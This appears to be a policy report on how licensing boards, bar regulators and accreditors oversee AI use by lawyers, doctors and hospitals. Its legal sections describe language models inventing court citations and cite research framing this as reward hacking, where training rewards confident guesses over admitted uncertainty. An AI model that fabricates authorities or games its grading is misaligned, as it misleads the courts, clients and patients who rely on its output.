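# Professional bodies as an independent layer of AI oversight

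## What professional bodies are and what oversight requires

A professional body is an organisation through which an occupation sets or enforces standards for its own work. Examples include the American Medical Association, the state boards that license doctors, the private organisations that inspect hospitals, and the engineering societies that write technical standards. Most are far older than modern artificial intelligence, but they now deal with it because it has entered the work they oversee. Lawyers draft briefs with language models, hospitals buy software that reads scans, and some companies offer the public advice that used to come only from a licensed person. Professional bodies could therefore provide a layer of AI oversight separate from government and from the companies that build the models, though how much they can do depends on powers they acquired for a different purpose.

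### The professional bargain

Those powers rest on an exchange. The public cannot judge expert work, so the state gives a profession a monopoly over it, and the profession in return agrees to regulate itself.

*Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (Arrow, 1963) is the classic account of why the public cannot judge professional work. Arrow pointed out that a patient cannot try out a treatment before buying it, and that serious illness is too rare for patients to learn from repeated experience. What the patient buys is also mostly knowledge, and a patient who knew enough to price that knowledge would already have it. Because patients cannot judge treatment for themselves, they rely on trust, which society supports with strict rules about who may practise.

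*Community Within a Community* (Goode, 1957) gives a sociological account of a profession as a community without territory, which has power over its members and gives them a shared identity, a common language and a lasting status. The community needs this power because clients bring problems they cannot solve themselves, which gives every practitioner chances to exploit clients. Members accept the control partly because it protects them. Colleagues understand that some honest judgements will turn out wrong, while an injured client may not.

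In law, the monopoly takes the form of reserved work, which only licensed people may do. Anyone else who does it commits unauthorised practice. The arrangement can be revoked, at least in principle. Cruess and Cruess (2005), in *The Medical Profession and Self-Regulation*, call it a social contract and stress that society used legislation to delegate the power to regulate and can take that power back.

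Experts can serve the public badly even when the case for delegating to them is sound. Arrow granted that limits on entry suit the doctors already in practice, and that licensing keeps cheaper workers away from tasks that need only a fraction of a doctor's training. He still thought the monopoly explanation for licensing weaker than the obvious one, because doctors alone could not have produced the public pressure behind the laws. Later critics were harsher. Cruess and Cruess report that by the late twentieth century many social scientists considered medicine's standards weak and unevenly applied, and accused doctors of shielding colleagues who performed poorly. Although they favour self-regulation, Cruess and Cruess concede that many of these criticisms proved accurate.

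AI strains the bargain in two ways. First, a licence certifies training at one moment, and Arrow credits a colleague, R. Kessel, with the remark that it does not guarantee good performance as medical technology changes. A licence earned in 2005 does not show that a doctor can supervise a diagnostic model. Second, the bargain assumes that the profession alone holds the relevant knowledge. Weiss and Richman, in *Professional Self-Regulation in Medicine*, argue that electronic records and diagnostic software are already weakening that assumption inside hospitals. The assumption looks even weaker for the models themselves, since a person can know medicine or law and still know little about how a developer trained a language model or why it fails.

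Arrow also points out that a monopoly is only one possible answer. A state can license an occupation and exclude everyone else, certify those who meet a standard but leave buyers free to go elsewhere, or leave buyers to themselves. Arrow thought the right option depends on how hard people find it to choose unaided and how serious their mistakes would be. This is a reasonable test for an AI product that gives medical or legal advice.

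### Who can take away what

Organisations called "professional bodies" have very different powers. The quickest way to tell them apart is by whom each one binds and what that person or organisation stands to lose.

| Kind of body | Whom it binds | What it can take away |
|---|---|---|
| Professional association, such as the American Medical Association or the American Bar Association | Members, who join by choice | Membership, but no licence |
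| Licensing board, such as a state medical board | Everyone who holds a licence from that state | The right to practise |
| Accreditor, such as the Joint Commission | Organisations that apply for accreditation | Accreditation, with whatever benefits governments or insurers attach to it |
| Standards-setting society, such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers | Nobody, until a law, a contract or a buyer adopts the standard | Its certificate, if it runs a certification scheme |
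| Union, such as a teachers' union | Its members, and employers that have signed an agreement with it | Labour |

A professional body with little formal power can still have influence if a more powerful body uses its work. For example, state authorities that discipline lawyers may follow the reasoning in the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, on lawyers' use of generative AI, although the opinion itself has no disciplinary force. This dependence on other bodies can also leave gaps in oversight. Cruess and Cruess observed that boards, certifying bodies, associations, hospitals and universities share responsibility for addressing doctors' conflicts of interest, but only a few of them have legitimate power to gather information and impose real sanctions.

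Two American bodies test the sorting, because each looks like something it isn't.

The Joint Commission is a private non-profit organisation that accredits hospitals. Its board has 21 voting members, including representatives of the American Hospital Association, the American Medical Association and three other medical and dental bodies; seven seats go to public or at-large members (The Joint Commission, 2024). Accreditation is voluntary, but hospitals that want payment from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, must show that they meet federal health and safety conditions. A state agency can inspect them, or, as The Joint Commission's *Federal Deemed Status Fact Sheet* explains, the government will "deem" them compliant if an approved accreditor has passed them. Many states also accept the accreditor's survey in place of their routine licensing inspection.

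A private certificate can therefore qualify its holder for public money, but the government decides who may issue one. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, must approve each accreditor and renew the approval at least every six years. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Application From The Joint Commission* (2025) extended the Joint Commission's approval to July 2030. Several commenters complained that the Joint Commission's fire-safety rules went beyond the federal ones, and one asked CMS to limit the Joint Commission's ability to exceed them. CMS replied that an accreditor's standards may exceed the federal baseline. This leaves an accreditor room to add requirements for AI before any legislature acts.

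The threat behind such requirements is limited, because a hospital that gives up accreditation can turn to state inspectors instead and keep its Medicare payments. Another accreditor, ACHC (2026), tells its customers that state oversight may temporarily replace an accredited hospital's deemed status if government inspectors find serious failings. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation facilities, limits fee-based consulting* also reports CMS's concern that some providers had kept their accreditation after Medicare or Medicaid had terminated them. The Joint Commission therefore belongs among the accreditors, but much of its power comes from the government.

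A state medical board is a public authority, although it resembles a guild because the state staffs it mostly with doctors. Florida's statute reserves 12 of the board's 15 seats for licensed physicians (Florida Senate, *Board of Medicine*, 2022), and physicians hold nine of the 14 seats in Oregon (Oregon Medical Board, *About the Board*). In both states, the legislature created the board, the governor appoints its members and the senate confirms them. The Texas Medical Board can cancel, revoke, suspend or limit a doctor's licence on proof that the doctor broke the state's medical practice law or the board's own rules, a power that no association has over its members.

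State medical boards differ in how much power they have. According to the *Guide to Medical Regulation in the United States*, published by the boards' own federation (FSMB), some boards hold all licensing and disciplinary powers themselves, while others sit inside a larger department and in some cases only advise it. This difference matters in Utah's dispute over AI prescribing. Boards also don't always exercise their statutory powers themselves. Weiss and Richman describe how boards defer to peer review, in which committees of a hospital's own doctors examine cases that went wrong. This passes the state's authority to close colleagues of the person under review.

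### The four parts of oversight

In this report, oversight requires a standard, access to information about what happened, a judgement against the standard, and a consequence. Publishing guidance alone is not oversight, though it is easily mistaken for it.

The list follows the academic literature on accountability fairly closely. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which is about the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Olsen's 2015 definition, quoted in the Cambridge chapter *Introduction*, explicitly requires someone to set norms for assessing conduct as well as establish the facts. Bovens limits accountability to explanations after the event. Oversight is broader because it also includes decisions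 made beforehand, such as granting a licence or permission to release a product.

Bovens does not count transparency alone as accountability, because publishing a report to the world at large gives nobody in particular the job of questioning the company. He also notes that a forum can pass judgement without imposing the consequence itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failing and leave parliament to act on it. Similarly, an association without licensing power could set the standard and judge conduct against it, while a board, a court or a large buyer imposes the consequence. Someone must still impose one, because the standard alone is not enough.

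A medical board with full powers has all four parts of oversight over an individual doctor. The law and the standard of care (the level of skill and caution that a board or court expects) provide the norm, complaints and investigations provide the facts, and the board decides whether to act on the doctor's licence.

Even in hospitals, information is the weak part of oversight. Weiss and Richman estimate that a hospital's peer review committee looks at perhaps a few dozen bad outcomes a month, while order-entry software checks thousands of entries a day for errors. The law also shields peer review records from discovery in malpractice suits. This protection encourages doctors to speak frankly to one another, but it also keeps what they say from everyone else.

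AI makes it harder for a professional board to get the evidence it needs. A board investigating a harmful prescription can ask the doctor what the software recommended and what the doctor checked. But the software's developer, which the board does not license, holds the evidence about why the software made that recommendation, such as test results and training records.

### Independent of whom?

People who call a professional body independent may mean that the AI developer does not control or pay it, that the state does not control or pay it, or that its judgements do not depend on what its members earn. A body can be independent in one of these senses but not the others.

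Doctors' licence fees fund the medical board, so an AI company has no obvious financial hold on it. But the board depends on the state, because the governor appoints its members and, in most states, the legislature determines its resources. It is also not well separated from doctors' financial interests, since practising doctors hold most of the seats and a cheap automated substitute for a consultation threatens their income. A union can be independent of both the state and the developer and still exist to defend its members' pay. A research institute that relies on a grant from an AI company may have no licensed members to protect and no tie to government, yet depend on the firm it studies.

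A body can also have its own financial interests, as the Joint Commission does. Hospitals pay for its surveys, and one commenter on its 2025 application objected that it also sold training materials through a for-profit arm. CMS (2026) has since tightened the rules for all accreditors of this kind. They may not run mock surveys for providers they accredit before a first inspection or in the 12 months before a renewal, and their inspectors must take the same federal training as state inspectors. The changes take effect on 16 June 2027, according to the American Hospital Association. These rules don't involve AI developers, but they suggest that outside supervision can make a body less dependent on those it oversees while making it more dependent on the state.

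People with a financial interest in a judgement can still be right. Doctors who object to software that prescribes drugs may be protecting both their patients and their fees. Their interest is a reason to ask for the evidence behind the objection and to check whether people with no financial stake agree.

### The use and the model

Oversight can also apply at different levels. Use-level oversight controls how people use a model in one setting. For example, a hospital might require a radiologist to read every scan before an AI system's finding enters the patient's record. The Joint Commission's certification for hospitals that use AI works at this level. Model-level oversight controls how a developer trains, tests and releases the model. For example, a rule could require a developer to test a new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to hold it back if the safeguards fail.

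Professional rules fit the first level well. The law article *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* argues that existing rules on licensing, malpractice and loyalty to the client mostly carry over to AI while a licensed person supervises it, though it adds that a professional who does not understand the technology is unqualified to supervise. For software that gives advice alone, the article proposes that the system itself obtain a licence in advance. It also questions whether discipline would work, since the threat of losing a licence may change how a doctor behaves but is unlikely to change how a machine-learning system does, and punishing the programmers makes less sense the more independently the system operates.

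A more basic difficulty with programmers is that American law generally lets people write software and train models without a licence, so no board could take one away. Professional discipline, as Bovens describes it, also measures one person's contribution against the standards of that person's profession. Hundreds of people may shape a large model, which makes it hard to find out who did what inside the organisation, a difficulty Bovens calls the "problem of many hands". Courts and public agencies often avoid this problem by holding the organisation itself to account, but a licensing board built to judge individuals usually cannot.

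Professional bodies therefore have the most power over doctors, lawyers and, through accreditation, hospitals. But decisions about training and releasing the most capable general-purpose AI models belong to the companies that build them, known as frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies employ few of the practitioners whom professional bodies regulate, so it is unclear whether those bodies can hold them to any standard.

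## The duty to check AI output in the legal profession

The legal profession regulates AI by giving lawyers a duty to answer for whatever a model produces for them, much as if a trainee had drafted it, rather than by regulating the model or its developer. A state bar, the body that oversees a state's lawyers, can enforce this duty without seeing any training data or test results. State bars also have an advantage over medical boards, because the judge or the opposing side can look up the earlier decisions a lawyer cites to support an argument in court and prove that a model invented one.

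AI models sometimes invent court cases, an error usually called hallucination. The problem became famous in 2023 with *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of rulings on the problem, the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned them, the lawyers stood by the cases and submitted purported copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

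### Opinion 512, duty by duty

The ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512 on 29 July 2024 (Muchman, 2024, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*). Ethics opinions interpret existing conduct rules and make no new ones. In this one, the committee explained what lawyers' existing duties mean when they use generative AI.

The first duty is competence. A lawyer must reasonably understand what the particular tool can and cannot do, though without having to become an AI expert, and must keep up as the tool changes. The lawyer must also check the output. The committee set no fixed amount of checking, saying that it "will necessarily depend on the [generative AI] tool and the specific task." Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, points out that this leaves each firm to design its own process.

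Some AI tools learn from what users type and could reproduce one client's information in an answer to someone else, even a colleague at the same firm. The duty of confidentiality therefore requires lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into such a tool. A standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough, because the client has to understand the actual risk. Lawyers should also read the tool's terms of use and privacy policy, or consult someone who has.

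The duty to tell clients about AI use is less strict. Lawyers don't have to disclose every use, but they must do so if the client asks or if the output will influence a significant decision, such as when a lawyer uses AI to estimate how a lawsuit is likely to end.

Candour to courts is the strictest of the six duties. Before filing, a lawyer must review the AI tool's output, including its legal analysis and citations, and correct any errors. These include misleading arguments and missing authorities as well as invented cases.

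Managing lawyers have supervisory duties over generative AI even if they never use it themselves. They "must establish clear policies" on how their firm may use it, train staff to follow those policies, and look into the security and confidentiality practices of outside vendors.

A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for hours worked. In the committee's example, a lawyer who spends 15 minutes giving an AI tool the facts for a pleading may bill for those 15 minutes and the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the time the tool saved. Lawyers who bill by the hour are therefore paid for the time they spend checking AI output, while those on a flat fee earn nothing extra for it.

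The ABA writes model conduct rules, and Opinion 512 interprets them, but neither binds a lawyer directly. Each state adopts its own version of the rules, usually through its highest court. A state that disciplines a lawyer over a fake citation charges a breach of its own rule on competence or candour.

### State bars and AI agents

Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* lists California, Florida, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania among the states whose bar regulators have issued opinions or guidance. Much of this guidance covers the same rules as the ABA's Opinion 512. Mississippi's Ethics Opinion 267 repeats a passage of the ABA opinion word for word, including the part on verification that critics like least.

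In August 2025 the California Supreme Court asked the state bar to consider AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of tasks with little human prompting. The bar's trustees approved updated guidance on 14 May 2026, according to the State Bar of California's *Ethics & Technology Resources*.

Under the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a lawyer must not let an AI agent give legal advice, make substantive legal determinations or prepare and file pleadings without meaningful supervision and review. Agents may not communicate with a court on their own. Because an agent may have standing access to a firm's email and client files, the lawyer must also limit that access and keep the agent from sending client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review. The lawyer's obligation grows with the agent's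 autonomy. The lawyer must also reassess the system periodically, since a vendor's update can change how it behaves.

A human supervisor may not be able to keep up with an AI agent. Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* argues that the bar's supervision rules were written for junior lawyers and paralegals. It is unclear who counts as the supervising lawyer when an agent analyses data overnight, or what adequate supervision means for software that works faster than people can read. A lawyer can review a finished brief, but reviewing the many small choices behind it, such as which documents the agent set aside as irrelevant, may take as long as doing the work by hand.

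California's guidance still only interprets older rules. Amendments to six conduct rules, which a bar committee approved for public comment in March 2026, would make binding changes. The central proposal is in the title of LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). Esquire Solutions' *California Ethics Panel Turns Up the Heat on Artificial Intelligence* notes that the amendments would carry disciplinary authority, unlike the advisory opinions other state bars have relied on. The amendments were still pending in October 2026 (Demir, *Commit or Abstain?*, 2026), as was a Texas proposal under which anyone signing a court filing would vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are genuine. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites an amendment to another state's court rules that requires verification that the authorities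 cited in filings exist.

### The Ayinde ruling in England and Wales

In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court of Justice set out English lawyers' duty to check AI output. The ruling dealt with the lawyers in two cases. In the first, a homeless man's claim for temporary housing, a junior barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. One had the reference number of a real decision about a charity's business rates. She denied using AI tools for the research and never gave a coherent account of where the cases came from. An earlier judge had ordered her and the law centre that gave her the work to pay £2,000 each. In the second, an £89.4 million claim against a bank, a solicitor relied on legal research that the client had done with AI. Of the 45 citations before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist.

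The court held that lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before advising a client or addressing a court. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. Judges can publicly criticise a lawyer who breaches the duty, but that alone will rarely be enough. They can also make costs orders, start contempt proceedings, or refer the lawyer to a regulator or, in the worst cases, the police. The court found grounds to start contempt proceedings against the barrister but chose not to, partly because she was extremely junior and her supervisors might share the blame. It referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators.

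The court also called for practical measures from heads of chambers, managing partners and regulators, and warned that judges in later cases would ask whether those leaders had done their part. The Bar Standards Board, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) and the Bar Council had all already published cautionary guidance between October 2023 and January 2024. Local Government Lawyer's *Senior judges fire warning over misuse of AI before courts* reports the court's conclusion that guidance alone was insufficient and that more had to be done to make lawyers follow it.

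The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) responded mainly with more guidance, though it also opened some investigations. It expanded its advice on supervision in June 2026 to address AI, according to New Law Journal, and in August, fourteen months after the ruling, it issued a formal warning notice. The SRA's *Misuse of AI* sets out the standards it expects of firms but does not prescribe how to meet them. Law Gazette counts 42 reports to the SRA of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, including false citations, poor supervision and breaches of confidentiality. Several investigations remain open. The Law Society of Ireland's *Solicitors under probe after false citations* (2026) reports that two of the solicitors under investigation work in immigration law, and that one of them admitted pasting emails into ChatGPT to "improve" them.

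### Why good experience with a tool proves little

The sharpest criticism of Opinion 512 is that it requires too little checking. The ABA committee wrote that a tool designed for legal practice, or for a discrete task such as generating ideas, "may require less independent verification or review", particularly where the lawyer's earlier experience with the tool gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) calls this wrong. Vendors keep changing their models, so a lawyer's experience from last month may be with a different product, and the committee itself described generative AI as "a rapidly moving target".

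A lawyer's own checks are also likely to be too few to show how often a tool invents citations, even if the tool never changes. If a tool invents one citation in 200, at random, about 78% of lawyers who check 50 of its citations will find no errors (0.995^50). But 50 clean results are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an error rate as high as one in 17. A lawyer would need to check about 600 citations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one invented case. If the lawyer instead stops checking and files ten briefs with 20 citations each, there is a 63% chance that at least one fabrication reaches a court.

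The rate of one in 200 is illustrative, and measured rates can be far higher. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports on 16,263 legal citations that language models produced in a test. The researchers confirmed 59% as real and could not verify 9%, which leaves about 31% fabricated. Users notice errors that frequent within a few answers. Relying on experience is most dangerous with a good tool, whose errors are too rare for one user to notice but common enough to embarrass a busy firm.

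Opinion 512 has a reasonable defence. The disputed passage permits less checking but still requires some, and one of its examples is generating ideas, where a bad suggestion does little harm. The opinion's section on candour still requires lawyers to review citations before filing, whatever their experience. A lawyer who must reread every contract that a tool has summarised gains little from the summaries. The committee would therefore let a lawyer test the tool on a smaller set and, if the results are accurate, skip a full manual review. *National Law Review* itself recommends verification "according to risk".

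This defence works for brainstorming and for a rough first sort of documents, but it doesn't make personal experience a good reason to check less. How much a lawyer checks should depend on how much harm a missed error would do and how hard the error is to find, and looking up whether a case exists is quick. For contracts, the arithmetic above applies again, since a lawyer can find no errors in a sample of 50 and still easily miss a rare but expensive mistake. Pooled testing would be a better basis for trust. A bar association could run the six hundred checks that would burden a single lawyer as a modest project, and repeat them after each major update.

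Software could also show lawyers which answers most need checking. Demir gave ten models short passages from court opinions and asked which of several holdings (statements of what a court decided) belonged to the case cited. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had removed the correct holding, so the right answer was "none of these". The six text-generating models, mostly vendors' cheaper ones, chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. Demir then accepted the answer from the best of these six only if a second, much cheaper model agreed. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of all answers to 9.4%, but the share needlessly sent to a person for review rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Because about half the errors remained, Demir treats the second model as a guide to the lawyer's reading, not a substitute for it.

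Reading the cited case is important because many bad citations refer to real cases. Charlotin's database contained 2,203 matters on 19 October 2026, and Demir counts 933 in which somebody cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. A lawyer who only confirms that the case exists would miss these errors.

### Courts impose most of the penalties

That total of 2,203 is the most recent available, and 1,264 of those cases date from 2026. Charlotin collects decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was unconfirmed. The count therefore includes warnings as well as punishments, and many of the people involved are not lawyers. Vaquill found that, of the 1,492 American entries on 12 October, 885 involved people who represented themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

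Of the 587 lawyer entries, 158 had a dollar figure, with a median of $3,000. The largest was $110,204, in an Oregon case where the court described the lawyers' attempt to correct the record as a cover-up. These figures mix fines with awards of the other side's legal fees. Courts have also suspended lawyers or removed them from cases. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. That same month, Amir (2026) reported in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* that a judge had removed the lawyers on both sides of one case.

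Discipline by the profession itself is much harder to find. Charlotin's database covers courts and tribunals, so it will miss many bar proceedings, which are slow and often confidential. Vaquill found a professional sanction flagged in 116 of the 587 lawyer entries, about a fifth. That figure overstates bar discipline if it includes suspensions ordered by courts. In one clear example of bar discipline, Colorado's disciplinary judge suspended a lawyer in 2023 for a year and a day, with 90 days to serve and the rest on probation. The lawyer had noticed the fake cases before a hearing, kept quiet and then blamed an intern.

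Courts can refer a lawyer to the bar, but American judges usually don't. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, written for the Maryland State Bar Association, breaks down the American entries by year:

| | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| All American entries | 524 | 668 |
| Entries involving lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| Monetary sanctions | 97 | 58 |
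| Referrals to disciplinary authorities | 59 | 21 |

The proportions don't seem to support Langham's view that these numbers show a crackdown by judges who have run out of patience. Monetary sanctions fell from 19% of entries in 2025 to 9% in 2026, and referrals fell from 28% of the entries involving lawyers to 8%. Some of the fall may be due to delay, since a judge can find a fabrication months before deciding on a penalty. Even so, judges refer lawyers less often than *Ayinde* would imply, where the court thought referral likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer puts false citations before a judge.

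Several judges have linked the size of the penalty to what the lawyer did after the error was discovered. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court imposed a $2,500 penalty and wrote that a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have received less. This gives lawyers a reason to admit errors, but it may do less to make them check AI output beforehand, because a lawyer who expects to apologise promptly can also expect a mild penalty.

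### Have the penalties reduced the errors?

Raw counts suggest that the duty to check AI output has not curbed AI errors in court filings. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) recorded 149 cases in Charlotin's database in June 2025 and 690 that December. American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, then to 361 in a little over nine months of 2026. *Mata* was international news in 2023, so someone in most of these lawyers' offices had probably already heard of the danger. Agar-Ward's *SRA warns over AI misuse following rise in blunders* names two large firms, Pinsent Masons and Sullivan & Cromwell, among those caught out. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led the AI subcommittee at a firm with a written policy and more than 200 trained staff. After learning that his filing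 contained invented quotations, he sent the court a correction that only deleted the quotation marks, so the brief still misdescribed the cases. The court fined him $2,500.

More recent totals are a little more encouraging. Setting the December 2025 count beside Charlotin's figure of 1,455 for 17 May 2026 and Demir's for October gives the pace at which the database has grown:

| Period | Cases added | Average per day |
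|---|---|---|
| 9 June to 16 December 2025 | 541 | 2.8 |
| 16 December 2025 to 17 May 2026 | 765 | 5.0 |
| 17 May to 19 October 2026 | 748 | 4.8 |

The pace of recorded cases nearly doubled and then levelled off. If lawyers' use of AI kept growing in 2026, as seems likely, the error rate per filing may have fallen. But the evidence is thin, because Charlotin sometimes adds cases late and a small project may be able to process only a limited number.

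Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contain a fabrication. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) describes the known cases as a tiny share of American litigation, but notes that undetected ones are a danger in themselves. Professional discipline cannot reach the largest group of offenders, people who represent themselves, because they hold no licence. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that these litigants lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. The same paper cites a federal court that turned to heavier sanctions because lighter ones had not deterred lawyers, and it describes sanctions as reactive and uneven.

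Penalties do not seem to have stopped the problem, though they may have slowed it. They have probably helped the courts more than they have improved the reliability of AI, since opposing lawyers learn from each public ruling to look up citations.

### What vendors changed

Most rulings cannot put pressure on a vendor because they don't establish which product failed. Vaquill found that 466 of the 587 entries for American lawyers list the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". ChatGPT is the tool named most often, but roughly 30 to 40 entries name a product sold specifically to lawyers. In April 2026 a federal appeals court held a lawyer responsible for a bad filing to which CoCounsel, an assistant from the legal publisher Westlaw, had contributed. The court warned that the risk of error remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

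Demir cites a preregistered evaluation in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although vendors had marketed some of the tools as hallucination-free. California's guidance now warns lawyers not to rely on "generalized marketing assurances" about confidentiality, which gives vendors some reason to document how they handle client data.

The clearest commercial response is a market for checking citations. Charlotin has used the database to build PelAIkan, an automated reference checker, and Vaquill publishes guides to citation checking alongside the data it sells. According to UNC Law Library, legal databases have also had to choose how to represent hallucinated authorities. These changes help lawyers find or recognise errors after a model has made them.

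There is much less evidence that the duty to check has affected the models. *Who Checks the Citations?* tested eight generations of ChatGPT models and found no consistent decline in invented citations, according to Demir. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented them more often than the best model of mid-2024. Citing research by Kalai and colleagues, Demir attributes the persistence partly to how developers train and grade models. A model that always guesses scores higher on most tests than one that says it is unsure, so training rewards confident wrong answers. Only developers can change that, and the duty to check does not bind them. Lawyers can press for changes as customers, and some plaintiffs have tried suing AI companies for practising law without a licence, but a bar that disciplines lawyers cannot order developers to change how they train models.

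## Medical guidance and the certification of hospitals

Doctors, like lawyers, are responsible for how they use AI, but their mistakes are harder to trace than an invented court case. A patient who gets worse after an AI-assisted diagnosis might have got worse anyway, and the medical record may not show what the software recommended. Medical bodies have responded by issuing guidance on how doctors should use AI and certifying the hospitals that buy it.

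Most American doctors probably use AI already. *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) reports that 81% of the nearly 1,700 physicians in an American Medical Association (AMA) survey use it professionally, more than double the rate in 2023.

### Who answers for an AI-assisted decision

State medical boards can take away a doctor's licence, so their view of responsibility carries more weight than an association's. Their shared policy, FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), holds that a doctor who uses an AI tool is ultimately responsible for that use and should answer for any resulting harm. The boards have no direct authority over the tool.

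Doctors need a reason for accepting or rejecting the tool's recommendation. Following it without one may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. Doctors who reject it should record why and be ready to defend the decision if the patient does badly. The policy also states that the reason for disagreeing should generally be that the AI's recommendation would not meet the standard of care. This test is odd because there are often two acceptable treatments, and a doctor may judge the other one better for the patient.

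The FSMB would still allow doctors to use models that are too complex for anyone to follow step by step, but it expects the doctor to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the tool reached its answer and to explain why acting on it met the standard of care. It is fair to ask doctors to justify their decision, since they can point to the scan and the symptoms without knowing anything about the software. The demand for an interpretation is doubtful, because even developers often cannot explain how a large model reached a particular answer, so a doctor's account may be little more than a plausible guess. The FSMB also wants developers to design tools that medical boards can audit, which would help the boards investigate, but the boards cannot require it.

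A board should scrutinise a doctor's use of an AI tool more closely the nearer the tool's function comes to practising medicine, because the risk to patients is likely to be greater. But record-keeping isn't exempt. Poor records were the basis for 6% of the boards' disciplinary actions between 2015 and 2019, and a doctor who lets an AI note-taker write up a visit without checking the result will probably be held responsible for its errors.

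These duties mostly begin when a doctor chooses to use AI, which gives a cautious doctor a reason not to, and malpractice law adds another. Richard Anderson, who heads the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, said on a podcast that a doctor who follows an AI recommendation outside the standard of care, and whose patient is harmed, has by definition violated that standard. If the patient does well, there is no lawsuit, but the doctor has no more legal protection the next time. As Littrell reports, Anderson expects this imbalance to slow adoption, although he also thinks AI will eventually become the standard of care.

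Some people in the AI industry think doctors already have a duty to consult AI. In September 2026 the American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told a summit that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called it malpractice to diagnose or prescribe without checking AI. An OpenAI executive said much the same at the event, which AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic had helped sponsor. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in that view, and courts and boards decide what counts as malpractice. Still, if most competent doctors come to consult AI before certain decisions, a doctor who doesn't may eventually have to explain why.

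Like the FSMB, the World Medical Association (WMA, 2025), which brings together national medical associations, gives the doctor final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment, but it wants developers, doctors and healthcare organisations to share legal liability according to their roles. These two ideas are compatible if the doctor's duty to the patient is separate from who pays when something goes wrong. The FSMB policy has no comparable plan for sharing liability, perhaps because a medical board can discipline only the doctor. The AMA has proposed its own liability framework.

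The FSMB policy is not binding either, as JD Supra points out. Each state board has to decide how to apply it.

### How much AI may do without a doctor

In its statement on AI, the World Medical Association calls for a "physician-in-the-loop", meaning that a licensed doctor must review every AI output before it affects a patient's care and keep final authority over it. The association also accepts that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently, under human accountability. It's hard to see how both can hold, because a system isn't working independently in any useful sense if a doctor must first review each result.

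The AMA's governing assembly adopted a looser rule in June 2026. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) lists conditions for autonomous and semi-autonomous AI, including when it diagnoses or prescribes. A tool must fit into a physician-led team and operate "at the direction of the treating physician". It must also preserve continuity of care, meet liability and documentation rules, and come with transparent, auditable data showing that it is safe and effective.

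The AMA's wording arguably allows a doctor to direct a tool to renew routine prescriptions without reading each one. The condition on data may matter more, because people other than the developer can check the evidence it requires. But the AMA sets no safety threshold and names no auditor in its list. The AMA has separately called for risk-based federal oversight of generative AI in medicine.

The AMA was more exact about the AI that health insurers use to refuse payment. It wants insurers to give doctors and patients the clinical logic, evidence and version history behind a refusal. It also wants audits at least once a year, and whenever the model, its training data or the relevant clinical guidelines change materially. For doctors who use AI to write medical records, the AMA "highly recommended" training. Strict rules make sense for insurers' tools because they can cut off care, but a diagnostic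 tool can also get worse after an update, so the same audit schedule would suit both.

The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, comes closest to saying which decisions AI could make alone. Its ethics paper accompanied a press release on 31 August (ACP, 2026). According to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), the paper says autonomous AI should be rare and limited to simple, low-risk decisions, and that it should always be possible to bring in a clinician.

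The ACP's concern about lost skills also matters for every rule that relies on human review. Doctors who stop practising a task because software does it may no longer notice when the software is wrong. The ACP treats this as an ethical problem because patients suffer the consequences. The WMA suggests simulation exercises and periodic practice so that doctors can override a system or work without it. Without such measures, a hospital could have a doctor review the software's output for years while the doctor became steadily less able to catch its errors.

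The bodies also disagree about what patients should know:

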